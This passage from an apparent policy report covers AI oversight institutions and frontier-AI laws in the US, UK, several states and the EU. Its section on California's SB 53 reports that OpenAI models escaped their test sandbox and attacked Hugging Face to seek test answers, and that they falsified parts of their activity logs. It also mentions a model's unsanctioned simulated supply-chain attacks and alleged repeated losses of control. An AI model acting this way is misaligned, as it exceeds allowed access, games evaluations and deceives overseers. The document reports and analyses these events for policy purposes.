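The list of duties was less continuous than that. Lutnick kept voluntary testing agreements and evaluations of national security risks, but told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is missing from the list. He also gave the center the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which has nothing to do with testing. By March 2026 the official description had moved further. A presentation by NIST (2026) gives the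 center five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions in favor of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of the five is checking American models for catastrophic risks, yet the staff were doing that. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May 2026 deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, says the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see the most a model could do. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

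Microsoft signed agreements with the US center and the British institute on the same day, and describes both in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Some of the US institute's staff had stayed too. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer.

The center's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing the new testing agreements.

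The center's next name came from a government-wide order. On September 29, 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the replacement was "Super Intelligence" and that the order covered the whole executive branch. A day later, NIST staff edited the agency's general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but its link to the "AI Risk Management Framework" kept the old term.

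NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name but not the date of the change. The change must have happened between the order and November 8, when an Associated Press story used the new name. The page now commits the center to evaluating "SI systems" and the state of "international SI competition". SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reprinted the 2025 list of duties. The first item on the current list is the same, except that "AI" has become "SI" and a mention of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is gone.

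### The order to stop publishing

The bigger change came between the two renamings. On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary model reviews, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, worried that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought Trump's order was giving a new group work that the center already did.

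A detailed report on what a model can break into is useful to attackers, which is a real argument for secrecy. But the center had managed this problem before, and so has its British counterpart. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd agreed with the security aims of Trump's order but argued that published results help outside researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

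The center's later publications suggest that the part of Budd's argument about China prevailed. NIST's list of the center's output includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the reported halt: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The two institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) shows how much the center could still disclose. In one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another, the American models fully took over the target software in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The summary of results names Kimi K3 but reports the American models only as a group.

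ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the November story from the Associated Press, says the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too strong. Besides the Chinese evaluations, the center has released guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. On November 24, after the story ran, it opened a draft for public comment until February 22, 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft, which is about measuring *uplift*, the extra ability a person gets from using a model. A government would measure uplift to find out whether a chatbot helps a novice make a weapon, so this is close to the work the original institute was set up to do.

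NIST's list has no evaluation devoted to an American model after the joint test of o1 in December 2024. Such reports had stopped appearing about a year and a half before the center was reportedly ordered to stop, and the June order made it harder to start again. The center has published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations.

Over the same period the British institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American center may have been reporting its findings privately. Still, Americans who want a government's assessment of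 an American model currently have to rely on the British institute.

The center's private results don't seem to have mattered much either. It apparently tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and officials briefed Fall on the technical details. Transformer found that this had little effect on the decision, which politicians and advisers close to the president made among themselves. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The comparison makes Britain look a little better than it should, because its government has never had to decide whether to pull a leading American company's product from sale.

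By November the center had no permanent leader. PBS News described an informal reporting line from the center to the White House. This might get the center's findings to decision-makers, but it also makes it harder for staff to report something the White House doesn't want to hear.

### Money, and the bills to write the center into law

The American center has always been small. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brings its current annual funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates that a bare-bones center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in Trump's AI action plan would need $84 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this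 work as Britain does, the center would get $850 million.

The administration has not tried to deprive the center of money. Before Mythos came out, the White House asked Congress for $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because testing experts can earn far more in industry. Budd had addressed his letter about publishing to Kratsios a month earlier.

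The main bill to give the center a legal basis is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June 2026. It authorizes $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed, though Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

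According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work with more stability. Neither Transformer nor FedScoop mentions a requirement to publish results, so the center could become permanent and still not publish them.

The Great American AI Act would go further, authorizing $100 million and having the center license private auditors, which large developers would have to hire. By July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan had not formally introduced it, and it had lost most Democratic support because of its clause overriding state laws.

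As of July, the full House had not voted on H.R. 9363. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to put the original institute into law, but both bills expired when that Congress ended. Lewis found that agencies with a statute close less often, which is a good reason to want one. But a statute helps less when a center's main problem is that officials can ignore or silence it without closing it.

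### Telling a new label from a new function

Both institutes count as surviving under Lewis's rule for when an agency has closed. That rule suits a count of hundreds of agencies, but it is too coarse for these two. Five questions assess them better, and outsiders can at least partly answer each one.

| Question | UK since February 2025 | US, June 2025 to May 2026 | US since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
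| Do the duties differ once the old words are put back? | Slightly: bias out, crime in | Yes: opposing foreign regulation in, loss of control absent | No |
| Did senior technical staff stay? | Yes | Partly | Partly; no permanent leader by November |
| Do companies still hand over unreleased models? | Yes | Yes, and more companies agreed to | Yes, as of July |
| Does it publish findings on the leading American models? | Yes, often | No | No, and officials reportedly forbade it |
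| Do decision-makers use its results? | Probably | Unclear | Hardly, in the one known case |

The British renaming changed little besides the institute's name. The institute kept its staff and its access and continued to work on the same subjects. Critics objected to it dropping work that it had barely been doing. AI safety advocates lost the word "safety" in the name, and perhaps some symbolic support from the British government.

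The American center survived and kept much of its testing, but it lost most of its public output. It was renamed in June 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, though the second renaming changed only vocabulary. The June 2026 order changed far more, even though the center kept its name that month.

Both institutes still give government scientists early access to dangerous models, and the American one has agreements with more companies than it had under Biden. Only the British one still tells the public what those scientists find.

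Anyone can read a list of duties or count reports, but access and influence are harder to judge because outsiders depend largely on what officials and companies choose to disclose. The government did not announce even the halt on publishing, which became public because unnamed people described it to a newspaper.

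## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Companies choose which models to give the American testing center, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain accidents. Only California's law, SB 53, has taken effect so far. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three are milder than a related California bill that never became law.

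### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and the California legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and follow it
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely, which the press called a "kill switch"
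- check before release whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a $500 million cyberattack on infrastructure, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours

The penalty for a first serious violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill covered newly trained models only if training cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for those models was at least $10 million. The maximum could be lower for modified models.

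Developers would also have had to take steps to prevent other people from misusing their models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* identifies this duty as a main difference from the law that followed. The duty particularly worried companies that release their models' weights, because they can't control what happens to a model once anyone can download it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom to object that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

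Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics worried that a fixed threshold might catch routine AI work while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models.

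The veto message probably doesn't fully explain Newsom's decision. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and imposes its main duties only on the richest companies. The bigger difference between the two bills is how much they required of those companies.

### What SB 53 asks for, and what it lost

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their recommendations. His office described the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

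The new bill replaced most of SB 1047's duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose. Any developer over the computing threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standard for these documents, as the California Assembly Privacy Committee pointed out, so a company with a poor plan can comply by describing it accurately.

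Companies must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Attorney General can also penalize false or misleading statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

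Besides the audits and the higher penalty, SB 53 lost several smaller provisions in the legislature. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required developers to disclose publicly whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. The final law omits even this disclosure requirement. San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments in the final weeks restricted whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles, which left out most staff, freelancers and board members.

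In September 2025 the same outlet noticed another late change, which turned out ten months later to be the most important cut. Lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents, so that companies had to report them only when someone was physically harmed.

### New York's law changed after the governor signed it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to report even incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm. That autumn, San Francisco Public Press judged New York's bill tougher than California's.

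The comparison was out of date within about three months. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon pass "chapter amendments" to it. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025 and signed the amendments, S.8828, the following March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them an overhaul. They lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the prohibition on releasing dangerous models. Much of the remaining text follows SB 53.

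The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York also had an audit requirement, which negotiators "quietly stripped" after months of heavy industry influence. The state kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish annual reports.

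The RAISE Act is hard to classify when measuring how long laws last, because it formally survives under its original name but the text that legislators first passed never applied to any company.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law resembles California's and New York's, with one large addition: developers must hire an independent auditor every year. No state had required this before, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

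The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily, though it would have trouble ignoring what it had written. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which lets a company sell a bad investment as long as it discloses the facts.

California and New York had both dropped audits under pressure from industry, but Illinois didn't. The NYU center reports that technology lobbyists fought hard against the Illinois bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. Opponents of an audit have a weaker case when the companies it would mostly apply to don't object. The disclosures about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems can't be the reason Illinois kept the audit, because legislators passed the bill in May and the disclosures began in July.

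| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's decision | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits, January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
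| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Required kill switch | Yes | No | No | No |

John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute is usually wary of regulation, so his argument gives the laws some protection on the right, where much of the support for preemption comes from.

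### SB 53's first year

The main developers already had safety frameworks, so the duty to publish them has been the easiest part of SB 53 to satisfy. Enforcing the promises in them is harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The state took no public action. Because the law lets companies write their own rules, they are also the first to interpret them.

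The incident reporting had its first serious test in July, when OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to KQED, the company was measuring the models' hacking ability and had deliberately turned off their safety filters. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet, got out, and attacked Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

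Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
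- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. The fourth comes closer to applying than Snow's answer suggests. METR reported later in August that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state could still decide that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but that would depend on the evidence, and the office had little when Snow testified. The office's spokesperson later took the same position, telling Mission Local that the law does not make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

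Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress on his AI record when he said so, but the text of the bill supports him. The bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is much less clear whether the bill would have prevented anything. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years.

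Because audits were not required, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its conditions. They looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had seen irregularities as early as May, and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

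California has learned more by using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Under the emergency office's reading of SB 53, OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of those losses of control.

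Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. By then the law applied to OpenAI anyway, and a stricter version would also bind its competitors.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design safety practices and disclose their evidence because they know most about their own models, while the government checks their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems automate AI research and build their own successors.

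By that standard, the first year was disappointing. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence, but the most important evidence of 2026 came from the victim of an attack, investigators OpenAI invited, and subpoenas. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic. Another has joined the emergency office that receives the incident reports, so the study may still affect how the law works.

### Newsom's order brings back the kill switch

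On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the AI safety laws, and listed four ideas to study:

- independent verifiers working inside the large developers' labs
- independent checks of the frameworks and reports that companies must file
- a kill switch for frontier models, which verifiers would keep testing
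- a wider definition of "critical safety incident" that includes loss of control

Three of the four resemble parts of SB 1047, as *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) pointed out the same day. The governor was asking his staff whether ideas he had vetoed would work. The order also sped up work on two laws he had signed that month. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The agency must publish the certification criteria by May 1, 2027, and meet its duties under the auditing law by December 1. Neither law by itself requires frontier developers to hire an assessor or auditor, but they address one of the criticisms in the Carnegie study, since a state can't sensibly require audits until there are auditors it trusts.

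The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the order had asked. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them. The state would set baseline safety standards to replace the companies' own and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build better AI. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given any official comparable power to order a shutdown.

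None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass it, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. For now, the kill switch is only a recommendation from an outgoing governor's staff, so it does not yet count as a partial return.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could have blocked all of these laws before they took effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision as a condition on federal money. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, states that wanted funds from a broadband program would have had to stop regulating AI. On July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

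Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, was the next serious attempt. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some of the same broadband money. A draft leaked in November had criticized SB 53, but the signed version singled out only Colorado's law. Newsom's office responded the same day with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), which defended California's rules on frontier models, children's safety and deepfakes. In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described a federal challenge to the frontier laws as a possibility.

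The three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act draft was a more serious threat because it came with a federal safety law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Lori Trahan agreed, and she said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. In the same week OpenAI published its own plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Under the plan, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from going further.

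Many advocates thought the state laws would get stronger. Otherwise, this might have been a reasonable trade for them. On September 16 a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, asked for binding government standards, independent audits and a federal floor that states could build on. Two days later Newsom ordered the study that produced much tougher state proposals, which OpenAI's plan would have prevented.

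Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier safety part out of their draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with support from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). By December there were two rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations and could block dangerous models.

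| Bill | Sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Fewest detailed requirements; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable when their models harm outsiders in ways they didn't intend |

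The AI safety bill from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer began as an outline released on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The bill's regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

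None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In June 2025 the House wanted to preempt state laws for ten years and offered nothing in return. A year later the main offer was three years of preemption in exchange for a federal law. But sponsors lose little by leaving preemption out of a bill before it needs votes. They will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where they will probably need votes from Republicans who still want preemption.

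### Colorado signs first and retreats

Colorado passed a broad AI law before California did. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, but publicly asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. The law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risks. Businesses that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment, assess the systems' effects and notify the people affected. The companies that built the systems would have had matching duties.

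The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The next month legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mostly requires businesses to notify people about automated decisions and let them ask for a human review.

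Colorado's original act therefore existed for two years without ever applying to anyone. A count of laws signed in 2024 would include it, but it probably didn't change how companies behaved, apart from any preparations they made and then abandoned.

### Do laws last because they ask for little?

Much of the record fits that explanation. Newsom vetoed the demanding bill and signed a milder one. New York's law survived by becoming more like California's, and Colorado's law lost most of the duties it imposed. If that explanation is right, advocates must choose between strong laws that don't survive and weak ones that have little effect.

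Illinois's law, however, requires more than the two laws it copied, and it passed the legislature almost unopposed. California also signed its auditing bills a year after SB 53. It is now considering much stronger bills, in large part because SB 53 failed to catch the Hugging Face hack, so SB 53's weakness may lead to a stronger law.

Colorado's act was stricter than SB 53 and also affected thousands of employers, landlords, banks and hospitals, each with a representative in the legislature and a trade association. SB 53's main duties fall on a few companies that had already written frameworks. The number of companies covered can't fully explain opposition to AI bills, though, because SB 1047 would have directly covered very few. Start-ups and investors still fought it, partly because they feared it would eventually reach them.

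The time between signature and start date may matter as much. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it. Opponents of Colorado's act had more than 20 months before it was due to take effect, and they used that time to fight it. New York's amendments also came before any company had to comply. Once companies have hired staff and written their documents, they have paid most of the cost of complying and have less reason to fight. Freitas-Groff's finding that policies persist because people stop paying attention is consistent with this. By this reasoning, the duty most at risk is the Illinois audit, which doesn't begin until nearly 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. It is also the most demanding duty in any of the three laws, so if it starts on time and intact, the claim that only undemanding laws last will look much weaker.

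Modest requirements have clearly helped bills become law so far. There is hardly any evidence on whether they help laws last, because SB 53 is the only one of the three in operation and it is eleven months old.

None of the three states has had a new governor since its law was signed. Term limits barred Newsom from running again in November 2026, and his elected successor takes office on January 4, 2027. Hochul and Pritzker, who signed the New York and Illinois laws, both ran for another term. California's new governor could not repeal SB 53 alone or stop the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, from seeking penalties. But the governor appoints the head of the emergency services office, and so has a good deal of influence over which incidents count as worth reporting.

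## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

No single leader could weaken the European Union's AI Act as easily as a new governor could weaken California's SB 53. The Act applies directly in all 27 member countries, and only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose changes to it. A change then needs a majority in the European Parliament and, in the Council, where national governments vote, the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

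In 2026 the three institutions agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It barely changed the chapter on general-purpose models, the part that matters most to AI safety advocates.

### What frontier developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53. GPT-4, which was trained before the Act became law, probably exceeded this threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its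 training compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the heavier duties to models below the threshold.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also:

- test them, including by attacking them to find flaws
- assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure

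Providers of the most capable models must consider harms including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In 2025, the American testing center's list of duties left out loss of control.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is always more than fifteen times SB 53's. The 10^25 threshold is easier to change than the rest of the rules because the Commission can move it without a new law. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission could therefore exempt most companies by raising the threshold, without changing any of the duties.

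### Three governments against binding rules

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The chapter nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish information about their models and face no penalties at first.

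The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. They also feared that early rules would hold back European developers. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied along the same lines, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. Parliament's negotiators replied that without duties on the model's developer, the small companies building on it would be responsible for flaws they could not see or fix.

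The compromise of December 8, 2023 kept the duties binding but reserved the heavier ones for the largest models, which at the time were American. It also let developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but they got much of what they wanted on how companies would meet them. If they had won outright, the EU's rules would have been closer to the voluntary White House pledges.

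### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the systemic-risk duties in a few sentences. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a safety framework, much like those companies already published voluntarily, and gives it to the AI Office. It also files a report on each model before release. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, while SB 53's general limit is 15 days.

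Signatories also commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. As under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but in the EU a regulator sees the criteria and can fine a company that fails in the underlying duty to reduce risk.

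Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the other signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code went well beyond the Act. Signing brings less legal protection than companies might expect, because only official European standards create a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

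### What the omnibus postponed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the model rules took effect on August 2. By November it had reversed its position on the high-risk rules.

It had practical reasons. Standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the documents explaining how companies should comply. National governments, which do most of the policing of high-risk systems, were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had given the Commission a contact point for enforcement, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

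On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules only once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council removed the condition and turned the deadlines into fixed starting dates. The Commission also wanted to relieve companies of the duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to stop registering systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of the duty and a shorter form of registration in the final text.

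The legislators added a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Mondaq, a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed a deal expected in late April. The resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) exempted machinery from most of the Act and required the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first rules for high-risk AI were due to apply.

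| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2027 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
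| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |

The omnibus's only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a kind of executive rule, to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. That power might have let the Commission apply the Code's terms more widely, including to companies like Meta that won't sign. The Commission had never used it, so the loss is small.

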